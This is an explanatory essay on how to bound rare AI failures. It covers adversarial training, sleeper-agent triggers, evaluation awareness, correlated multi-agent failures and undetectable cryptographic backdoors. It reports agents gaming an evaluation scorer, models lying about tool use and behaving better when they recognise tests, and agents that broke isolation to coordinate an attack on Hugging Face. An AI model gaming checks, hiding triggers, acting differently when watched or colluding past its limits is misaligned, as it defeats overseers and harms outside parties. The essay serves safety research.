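Once a search has found failures, the developer can train on them. Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research tested how well this works on a deliberately simple task. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote one more. A classifier scored each proposed sentence for injury, and the system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold. A failure was a sentence that introduced an injury to a character and that the classifier let through.

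Ziegler and colleagues lowered the threshold as far as they could without noticeably spoiling the stories, and ended up rejecting any sentence that scored above roughly 0.2%. This discarded about a quarter of harmless sentences, but human raters still liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. A story has many harmless continuations, so discarding some does little harm to the stories. The same strictness might do more damage on other tasks, which the study did not test.

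Before setting this strict threshold, they had attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. In the first, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. The contractors only had to get an injury's score below 5%, a much looser threshold than the final one. They trained every version on 166,210 labelled examples, removing ordinary examples to make room for the new ones, so any improvement came from the kind of data and not the amount.

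| Measure | Before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a missed injury, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary story text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Attacks took about twice as long after the training, but one person using the tool could still beat the classifier in under half an hour. The last row gives little information about whether the true rate changed, because with only two misses before the training and two after, it could have risen or fallen severalfold. Finding those 2,447 injuries required labelling 100,033 examples. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that future work measure such low rates with multilevel splitting or prove an upper bound.

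Redwood's team later judged the project more harshly than it had in the paper. The team had hoped for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through, and concluded that it had fallen well short. It thought poor choices in its own training process might have been responsible, so it did not rule out that adversarial training could reach that goal.

### Searching over descriptions and internal states

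Some inputs are impossible to produce during training. For example, a model could misbehave only when its prompt contains the prime factors of a certain enormous number. The model can recognise the factors by multiplying them together. No red team can calculate them in advance, but someone might publish them after the model's release.

Paul Christiano proposed "relaxed" adversarial training for such cases, and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, developed the idea. The adversary only has to describe a kind of situation in which the model would misbehave, without producing an example. For any description α,

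p ≥ P(α) × P(harm given α),

where P(α) is the chance that an input in deployment fits the description. The inequality holds because the harmful cases that fit the description are some of all the harmful cases, and it becomes an equality if every harmful case fits. The adversary looks for the description with the largest product, and training penalises the model by that amount. In the example, "the prompt contains the factors" has a P(harm given α) of 1, so the penalty would equal the chance that the factors turn up.

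The difficulty is estimating P(harm given α) without an input to run the model on. In Hubinger's version, a more capable overseer built from the model itself inspects the model's internals, which requires a good understanding of how the model works. The Alignment Research Center's estimators could in principle make this estimate instead, with an attacker searching for distributions on which the estimated probability of catastrophe is high. So far, researchers have tested those estimators on language models only for single tokens.

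A critic of the proposal objected that penalising the model based on the overseer's verdict might teach it to hide its faults from the overseer. Hubinger replied that the overseer only has to work before the model becomes deceptive, so that training never produces a model trying to fool it. That makes the problem easier, but someone would still have to check that the training had not overfitted to the overseer's verdict.

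Latent adversarial training searches over the network's activations. For each training input, the method looks for a small change δ to the activations in some layer that makes the model behave as badly as possible. It then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite the change:

minimise, over the weights, the average of max loss(activations + δ), with δ no larger than ε.

An unknown trigger can affect the output only by changing the activations. If the changed activations lie within ε of those produced by some training input, the training covers the trigger even though nobody has found it. This argument requires the search to find the worst δ, but in practice a gradient search finds a bad one that may not be the worst. It is also hard to choose ε. If it is too small, the search may not reach the state that the trigger causes. If it is too large, the model has to resist many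 states that no real text could produce, and it may lose useful abilities.

### Triggers that survive adversarial training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the input, then tried to remove the behaviour. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training made the models recognise their triggers more accurately, so the behaviour was better hidden.

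Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt contains an exact phrase, which happens once in a billion prompts, and also when a prompt contains a similar phrase, which happens once in 10,000. A red team that doesn't know the exact phrase will find only the similar ones. Training on those failures could teach the model to misbehave only on the exact phrase, and the red team's next search would find nothing.

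On ordinary traffic, p has fallen from about one in 10,000 to one in a billion, but anyone who knows the trigger phrase can still produce the behaviour every time. If the phrase becomes common after release, perhaps because it is the name of a newly elected president, p will rise with it. Researchers can also construct triggers that no feasible test would reveal.

The sleeper-agent experiment shows that adversarial training can fail to remove such a behaviour. The researchers planted the behaviour, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training creates one. Later work on planted behaviours similarly found that auditors have more difficulty uncovering them in models that received better adversarial training before the audit.

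### Why the known attacks stop working first

After adversarial training, a developer can rerun the attacks that used to work and count how many still do. This count usually exaggerates the improvement in p. The model discussed earlier gives dangerous instructions openly in one answer in ten million and hides them inside a story in nine in ten million. If 99% of the failures the red team found are open instructions, training that eliminates only those reduces the success rate on the team's collection by 99% but reduces p by 10%.

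Chance can exaggerate the improvement further when a model samples its answers. A prompt enters the collection because it produced harm at least once. If every prompt in the collection has a 10% chance of producing harm each time it is run, about 90% will look fixed on a single rerun, even without any retraining.

Old failures can survive adversarial training. Redwood's final classifier resisted most attacks that contractors had written against earlier versions, but the attacks that did beat it worked nearly as well against those versions. Ziegler and colleagues therefore concluded that most of its remaining failures had been there before the adversarial training. Uesato and colleagues saw a more extreme case when they restarted their agents from every condition that had led to failure during training. One humanoid agent never failed from these conditions, although it still fell from other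 starting poses.

A better measure is the success rate of a held-out attacker, a person or program whose methods and findings the developer keeps out of training. In the Redwood study, contractors who attacked the later classifiers mostly found borderline injuries, which suggested that the remaining failures were mild. Researchers on the team then used the same tool with different strategies and produced examples of direct injury. A held-out attacker's success rate still isn't p, because the attacker also chooses the inputs, but it does show whether the training worked against attacks it didn't use. Once the developer trains on that attacker's findings, the next measurement needs a different attacker.

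### Automated researchers and ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that such training can generalise. In the study, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to invent training methods against ten common faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each method had about 30 minutes on one GPU to retrain a small open-weight model, typically with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and could not copy answers from a stronger model.

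For each fault, the agents tried to improve the model's results on three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closed. The agents' target was the geometric mean of these scores, which drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method had to improve every benchmark to succeed. A method also failed if it significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

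Chen and colleagues kept one further benchmark for each fault hidden from the agents. The top-ranked method did better than the untrained model on the hidden benchmarks for all ten faults. The selected methods also reduced the faults on larger models and in nearly all of the Petri audits, which were not used to choose the methods. However, when the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Measuring the same fault in several different ways seems to have provided some of the benefit of a more varied red team.

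These results are much more encouraging than Redwood's, but they concern faults common enough for a benchmark to detect. If a fault occurs in 40% of test cases and training halves that rate, a few hundred cases are enough to show the change. A benchmark of that size could not distinguish a failure probability of one in 10,000 from one in a million.

In a further experiment with a larger model, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. In 60 hours it reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This score is weaker evidence than the results on the hidden benchmarks, because the agent used Petri audits to improve its solutions and the 65% is the best Petri score from more than 50 attempts.

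A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these runs, but they warn that an agent that pursued reward more strongly could manipulate the evaluation itself. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that, even without cheating, automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that they had aligned a model.

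Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their agents have no measurable target to improve against when a failure is unknown or too rare for a benchmark. Their proposed remedies include models that forecast new kinds of failure and better estimators of very small probabilities, which would let agents train against failures that testers seldom or never see.

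## Whether the test resembles deployment

Random tests, rare-event estimators and red teams all use inputs the developer chose, so even an exact value of p on the test distribution can differ greatly from the rate of harm in deployment.

### What a change of distribution costs

Let P(x) be the probability of query x in the test, Q(x) its probability in deployment, and h(x) its elicitation probability. Here x includes everything the model receives, such as earlier messages and the output of its tools. Then

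deployment rate − test rate = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) × h(x).

This difference is largest if every query that is more common in deployment always causes harm and every other query never does. It then equals the sum of Q(x) − P(x) over the queries that are more common in deployment. Statisticians call that sum the total variation distance, or TV, so

deployment rate ≤ test rate + TV.

The total variation distance (TV) between the test and deployment distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no queries in common. Suppose tests have shown that the failure rate on the test distribution, p, is at most one in a million, and TV is 1%. The deployment failure rate could then be just over 1%, or about ten million failures in a billion interactions instead of a thousand. For example, the rate would be at least 1% if 1% of deployment queries included a kind of file that never appeared in the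 test and the model mishandled every one.

A cap on the density ratio gives a much better bound, as it does for optimisation: if no query is more than B times as common in deployment as in the test, the rate of harm rises at most B-fold. When the cap fails for some of the traffic, the two bounds combine:

deployment rate ≤ B × test rate + share of deployment traffic with a ratio above B.

For a test rate of at most one in a million, this gives:

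| What the developer knows | Highest possible deployment rate |
|---|---|
| TV is at most 1% | about 1% |
| No ratio is above 50 | one in 20,000 |
| No ratio is above 50, except on 0.1% of deployment traffic | about 0.1% |
| No ratio is above 50, except on a millionth of deployment traffic | about one in 20,000 |

Developers can rarely show that such a cap holds. Almost every long conversation is unique, so nobody can count how often its exact text occurs in the test or in deployment. A developer can group queries by topic or language and compare the groups, but this assumes that queries within a group are about equally risky in both settings. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can change its risk enormously, so this assumption can be badly wrong.

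It is also hard to put an upper bound on the share of deployment traffic that the test does not cover. By the rule of three, showing that this share is below one in a million takes three million deployment queries, all of them covered by the test, and nobody has those queries before release.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer can make a test more like deployment by using real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this with conversations from an earlier model. The company picks user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, and keeps each conversation up to the chosen message. The candidate model then writes the next reply. Automatic graders check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of a tool,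 and the share they flag is the forecast for deployment. After release, the same graders check real traffic.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before seeing the outcomes, but not entirely before the model's release. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the release, and registered a new set on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the results. They made the forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively.

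The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes, in which some kind of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. OpenAI's existing test set of hard prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave, predicted 7 correctly. Three of its six misses were for extremist content, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test could not detect a change.

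This comparison somewhat favours the simulation, because nobody knows before release which changes will be large. Over all 27 cases, including the small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16. Only four of the 13 large changes belong to the GPT-5.4 forecast.

Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

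| Behaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |

The forecast's largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic while pretending to have searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low, whereas assuming no change would have been about three times too low. The forecast was below the observed rate in 12 of the 20 categories, so it is a point estimate and cannot serve as an upper confidence bound.

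Most of the large errors came from the simulated environment rather than from changes in what people asked. Williams and colleagues found this by having GPT-5.4 reply again to conversations from its own deployment, which removes any change in the prompts. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging for common behaviours, but a change in traffic that shifts their rates by only this much could still include a new kind of query that causes a rare disaster.

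The simulation's size also limits what it can measure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of missing it is about 90%, yet a billion conversations would include about 100 such failures.

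The limit is weaker still for kinds of misalignment that nobody had thought to list. An automated audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds. If at most ten new kinds exist, and the audit always detects a kind that appears at least ten times, then each occurs less than about once in 35,000 conversations.

The study left out traffic from business customers and from developers who connect their own software to the model, as well as temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The density ratio for this traffic is infinite, so the forecast does not cover harm that occurs only there.

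Outside researchers cannot access OpenAI's logs, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private traffic.

### Recognising a test

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result. In the worst case, it never causes harm in a run that it detects as a test. If it detects 98.9% of tests, only 11,000 of a million tests without harm provide evidence about deployment. The 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate in undetected runs is then about one in 3,700, instead of three in a million. If it detects every test, harmless results give no bound.

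Current models can recognise traditional tests when asked. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. They relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions.

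The difference between the shares of the two sets that a detector like this flags is a lower limit on TV. For traditional tests and real use, TV is therefore at least about 93%, which makes the TV bound useless. For simulated and real conversations, the lower limit is only 0.3%, but TV could still be much larger, because another detector might tell the conversations apart by features that this one ignored.

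A model that recognises a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. In tests for scheming, the copies recognised 99.99% of the runs as tests, but GPT-5.2 itself mentioned an alignment evaluation in its reasoning in only 26.8% of them. In tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a high score), the figures were 100% and 1.2%.

A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 recognised tests 12.5% of the time and the newer Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test without being asked only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

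Donnelly and colleagues then looked for a way to detect when a model recognises a test without saying so. They trained a model to put a special symbol in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. Under the main instructions, the symbol appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 2.6% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark. It appeared on 14.8% of ordinary WildChat conversations. None of the methods they tried for reading the model's activations reliably predicted when the symbol would appear.

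Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap in six open-weight models. A simple probe of each model's activations could partly separate test prompts from ordinary ones, but its score correlated below 0.19 with whether the model mentioned a test. Developers therefore can't yet pick out the test runs that a model failed to recognise as tests and calculate a bound from those alone.

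### Behaving differently because of it

When a model recognises a test, the resulting bound on its unsafe behaviour is too low only if recognition changes what the model does. Researchers check this by altering the model's internal activity so that it mentions tests less often, then measuring its behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one such experiment from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more.

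Sonnet 4.5 may have behaved well because it recognised the tests, but the suppressed features might also affect behaviour directly. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations. They identified the 5,000 neurons in QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, whose activity differed most between reasoning that mentions a test and reasoning that does not. They then held each neuron at its average value for reasoning that does not mention a test.

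In Feng and colleagues' main experiments, between 12.6% and 51.8% of runs mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark, and changing some of the models' neurons reduced this to at most 1.4%. QwQ-32B also refused fewer requests after the change. However, refusals fell even among runs that did not mention a test, and the loss of the mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the decrease. The same neurons also push the model directly towards refusing, and when Feng and colleagues preserved that push, about half of the lost refusals returned while mentions of tests stayed rare. The rest of the decrease might come from changes in unspoken recognition of tests or from other effects of changing 5,000 neurons.

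Other experiments give mixed results. In one cited by Donnelly and colleagues, adding or removing a model's statements about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. In another, similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

The effect may also depend on the test's apparent purpose. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its abilities than when it treated the request as a test of its safety. This is a correlation, and the requests in the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests that recognising a test could make a measured failure rate too high as well as too low.

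Developers therefore have no standard factor for correcting a test rate. Even a factor measured on one version of a model might not apply to the next. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often an open model mentioned being tested.

A model may also rely on features of a test without intending to deceive. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that has accidentally learned to rely on such features from one that uses them to pursue different objectives in different contexts. The two look the same during the test, and either can behave unsafely more often in deployment than the test measured.

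### Failures with a shared cause

A test usually examines one run at a time, but a deployment may run thousands of copies of the same model at once. If each of N copies fails with probability p, the expected number of failures is still Np, but the chance that many copies fail together can be far higher than if they failed independently.

Suppose a company runs 1,200 agents and each has a 1% chance of failing, so the expected number of failures is 12. If the agents fail independently, the chance that 700 or more fail is about 10⁻¹⁰⁵⁰. Now suppose instead that the agents fail only because of a shared fault, which occurs in 1% of deployments and makes every agent fail. Each agent still has a 1% chance of failing and the expected number of failures is still 12, but the chance that 700 or more fail is 1%.

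Much weaker dependence also matters. If the failures of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the number of failures has a standard deviation of

√(Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)).

For the 1,200 agents, this is about 3.4 when ρ is zero and about 27 when ρ is 0.05. Testing agents separately on unrelated tasks can measure p but not ρ.

Shared causes of failure also weaken safeguards that use a second model. Suppose an agent's own checks and a separate monitor each miss 1% of dangerous actions. Together they miss 0.01% if their errors are independent, but 1% if they miss the same actions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model can fail simultaneously on the same inputs. Using a monitor built on another provider's model may not solve this. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language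 Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

Agents can also influence one another, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

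Unintended flaws in the benchmark made many agents' tasks impossible, which gave those agents a common reason to look for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. A message board let them divide up the work and recruit others. One agent coordinated much of this, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that could be traced back to it. METR found that the agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone.

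Dividing 700 by 1,200 does not give the probability that a single agent fails, because the 1,200 include only agents that had already joined the board, and what each did next depended partly on what the others had written. The incident is closer to one observation than to 700 as evidence of how often mass failures happen. METR's counts are also approximate, because it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and it describes those agents as often unreliable.

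A test of one agent running alone could not have revealed this failure, because the agent would have had no messages to read. The attack also took place during an evaluation, so an estimate that counts exposure only from public release would have left it out.

Agents can affect one another without exchanging messages. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studies language model agents in financial markets, where each agent's actions change the conditions the others face. If the agents make similar errors, those errors can build up over time.

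### From a rate per step to a rate per task

An agent may take hundreds or thousands of steps, such as running a command or editing a file, to finish one task. If each step causes harm with probability s, regardless of what happened before it, then a task of T steps causes harm with probability close to Ts when Ts is small. For a task of 1,000 steps, a rate of one in a million per step becomes about one in 1,000 per task. To keep the rate for a task of that length below one in a hundred billion, the rate per step would have to be below about one in 100 trillion.

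The steps of a real task depend on one another, but the rate of unsafe behaviour per task still can't exceed the sum of the rates for its steps. To use this bound, the developer has to measure each step's rate in the situations the agent actually reaches, which depend on its earlier actions, including its mistakes.

For example, suppose an agent has a one in 10,000 chance at each step of misunderstanding its task. It causes harm only after a misunderstanding, with probability 1% at each later step. If a developer tests single steps that start from correct work, the measured rate of harm will be zero. Yet a task of 100 steps causes harm about 0.4% of the time, and a task of 1,000 steps about 9% of the time. Making the task ten times longer makes harm about 23 times more likely, because an early misunderstanding is followed by more steps that could cause harm.

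Something similar happens in systems that divide work between agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a study of a system in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan in the first step was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

Replaying conversations tests one reply at a time, and it starts from situations that an older model helped to create. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns of chat and found no meaningful improvement. Agents are harder to simulate because their tools can change files and contact other systems. An unreleased model with access to the real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

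Williams and colleagues had one language model imitate the tools used by another. They tested this on about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI employees with GPT-5.4. The imitating model could consult the original record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A detector saw a real run and a simulated one, and had to say which was real. It chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time when the imitating model had all these resources, compared with 11.6% without them.

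The detector correctly told test from deployment 50.5% of the time. This is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but it does not show that the total variation distance between the two is small enough for a useful bound on rare harm. Even if no detector could do better, the distance could still be as high as 1%, and a better detector might find differences that this one missed.

Old conversations are least informative about new tools. If a developer lets an assistant make bank payments for the first time, no earlier conversation includes a payment. The developer can add the payment tool to old conversations, but in those conversations nobody was asking for a payment or trying to trick the assistant into making one. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

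A limited release would supply realistic conversations with the new tool. If users complete n independent tasks without a failure, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate for similar users and tasks. But these tasks are real use, so any failure does real harm.

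## When behaviour alone gives no bound

A limited release, like every test before it, shows only how a model behaves on the inputs it receives. Suppose a model f has passed all its tests, and a second model g gives the same answers as f on every tested input but gives dangerous instructions on one other input. Both models have the same test results, so any procedure that approves f based only on those results must also approve g.

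Ruling out g requires an assumption about how the system behaves on untested inputs. An engineer who has driven a 20-tonne lorry over a bridge can infer that a 15-tonne lorry is safe, because strain grows with load. Nobody knows a comparable rule for prompts, where one extra word can reverse a model's answer.

Random tests can't rule out g either. By the rule of three, passing them only gives an upper bound on how common g's bad inputs are in the test distribution, and those inputs may be more common in deployment.

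### The chance of hitting a trigger

Suppose a model fails only on inputs that contain a trigger, and a query drawn at random from the test distribution contains the trigger with probability p. The chance that at least one of n such queries contains it is at most the sum of their individual chances, np. If p is one in a billion, a million queries have at most a one in a thousand chance of containing the trigger.

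Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help a tester when triggers are random and each input has the same probability p of being one. Until a query hits a trigger, the model answers exactly as a safe model would, so its answers give no hint about where to look next, and the limit is still np. This result applies only to triggers that leave no trace in ordinary answers. If phrases similar to the trigger also produced slightly odd answers, a tester could use those answers to guide the search.

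A trigger of ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 is one of 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, possible sequences, so one guess succeeds with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. A tester who made a billion guesses a second for 14 billion years would find the trigger with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁴. Longer prompts barely help, because even a prompt of a million tokens contains only about a million overlapping ten-token sequences, which raises the chance per prompt to about 10⁻⁴⁴.

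A very low upper bound on p for ordinary traffic would therefore be correct, but useless against someone who knows the trigger.

Srivastava works out how wrong a tester's estimate must then be. Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger and δ the share of deployment inputs that do, and suppose that the model always causes harm on those inputs and never on others. With probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, none of n random tests contains the trigger. The tester then has to give the same estimate t for this model, whose true rate of harm is δ, and for a safe model, whose true rate is zero. The two errors add up to at least δ, so their average over the two models is at least

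(δ/2)(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million, δ is 1% and the tester runs 100,000 tests, the average error is at least 0.45 percentage points, whatever method the tester uses. Srivastava's theorem has the same form, with a quarter in place of the half.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

A trigger can be common in deployment but absent from tests if someone planted it in the model and kept it secret. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that whoever trains a model can hide a trigger so well that finding it would require breaking modern cryptography.

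In one example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly alter any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it.

One version of the backdoor uses digital signatures. A secret key produces the signatures and a public key checks them, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the secret key. The company treats one part of each loan application as a message and another part as its signature, and builds the checking routine into the classifier. When the signature is valid, the routine overrides the normal decision. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse.

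No efficient algorithm that can only query this classifier will find an input on which it differs from the honest one. Reading the classifier's code doesn't help find one either, although it may reveal that the checking routine exists. Srivastava's own cryptographic construction is weaker in this respect. Its trigger is a pair of values, one of which is a secret one-way function of the other, so a tester who extracted that function from the weights could calculate any number of triggers.

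Goldwasser and colleagues also build backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with access to all the weights and training data. They do this for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, in which the first layer's weights are random and training sets only the last layer. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but draws the random weights from a doctored distribution. For networks with cosine units, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. For networks with ReLU units, it assumes that a hidden pattern in noisy data is hard to detect.

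However, this second kind of backdoor is easy to copy. The key is added to the input, so anyone who has both the original and altered versions of one application can work out the key. The signature version doesn't have this weakness, because seeing old signatures doesn't help anyone produce new ones.

Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. Adding random noise to the inputs helps if the noise is larger than the change to an input that triggers the backdoor. However, an attacker who knows how much noise will be added can design a backdoor that survives it.

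These results matter a great deal to anyone who uses a model that a stranger trained, but much less to a developer who trains honestly and worries about what the model has learned by itself. There is no evident reason for ordinary training to produce a signature checker, and nobody would hold the key if it did. The stronger proof also covers only networks with a random first layer, whereas developers train every layer of a language model. The theorems rule out a detector that works on *every* model, but they do not estimate how often honest training produces a hidden trigger.

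### When a defender can win

A defender doesn't have to find the trigger in advance. It may be enough to recognise it when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this easier task as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest model that answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
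3. The attacker builds a backdoored model that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from the honest model on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to tell which. The defender can read the whole model.

The defender has a chance only because the trigger is chosen at random. An attacker who could choose the trigger before choosing the honest model could make the two cases look identical.

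Christiano and colleagues prove that the lowest error a defender with unlimited computing power can achieve is proportional to ε times the VC dimension of the class of possible models, until it reaches the 50% error of guessing. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs on which models in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers.

The defender can win by learning the honest model's answer from the suspect model itself. The defender draws fewer than about 1/(5ε) random inputs, records the suspect model's answers, and uses them to predict the honest model's answer on the input in question. A sample this small usually contains no input on which the backdoored and honest models differ. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and rejects the input if the result differs from the suspect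 model's answer.

A rarer trigger is therefore easier to catch this way, although it is harder to find by testing. For a class with a VC dimension of a trillion, a backdoor that affects one input in 10⁵⁰ is far rarer than the threshold requires. But the general version of this strategy takes exponential time.

If an efficient algorithm can learn every model in a class from examples, the same voting method defends that class efficiently. But if one-way functions exist, and if programs can be scrambled so well that nobody can tell apart two with the same behaviour, no efficient defence covers every Boolean circuit of practical size. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence covers every large network either.

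Decision trees show how a defender can use a model's structure instead of relearning its behaviour. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A leaf d tests deep is reached by a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of uniformly random inputs. Suppose the backdoor changes the answer on at most one input in 10¹⁸. The depths of the leaves that the trigger reaches in the honest and backdoored trees must then add up to at least 60, or the trees would disagree more often, so at least one of these leaves is 30 or more tests deep.

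If the honest tree has 1,000 leaves, a random trigger reaches a leaf at least 30 levels deep with probability at most 1,000 × 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a million. A tree in which the trigger does reach a leaf that deep is therefore almost certainly the backdoored one, so the defender can reject any input that reaches such a leaf. This check takes no more time than running the tree once.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, but they note that a deceptive model's trigger would arise from the training data and the model's architecture rather than at random. If training produced the trigger once, relearning the model from its own answers might produce it again. They are more hopeful about defences like the one for decision trees, which could look for the mechanism by which a model concludes that it is in training. They also note that a developer can see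 the whole training process. In their proof for circuits, one secret from the construction of the backdoored model would be enough to expose the trigger.

### Broader claims of impossibility

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) draws a much stronger conclusion, offering five mathematical arguments that safe and highly capable AI is unattainable. Two of them concern verification and the number of safe models.

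In the verification argument, a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables becomes a model that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on all others. The model is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ inputs. Checking this is coNP-complete, which means that a fast method for every such formula would also solve a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

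Yao's proof covers only error tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of variables, although Yao claims that the difficulty persists for the error rates society would demand, such as one in a billion. A tolerance of one in a billion limits m to 29, and a computer can check all 537 million inputs one by one. With 100 variables, a formula might be false for a single input that nobody could find, but the model would then fail on less than one in 10³⁰ random inputs and easily meet the tolerance. As m grows, a fixed tolerance therefore moves out of the range where the proof applies, not into it as Yao says. The single failing input matters only if somebody knows it or it is common in deployment, which is the problem of the secret trigger again.

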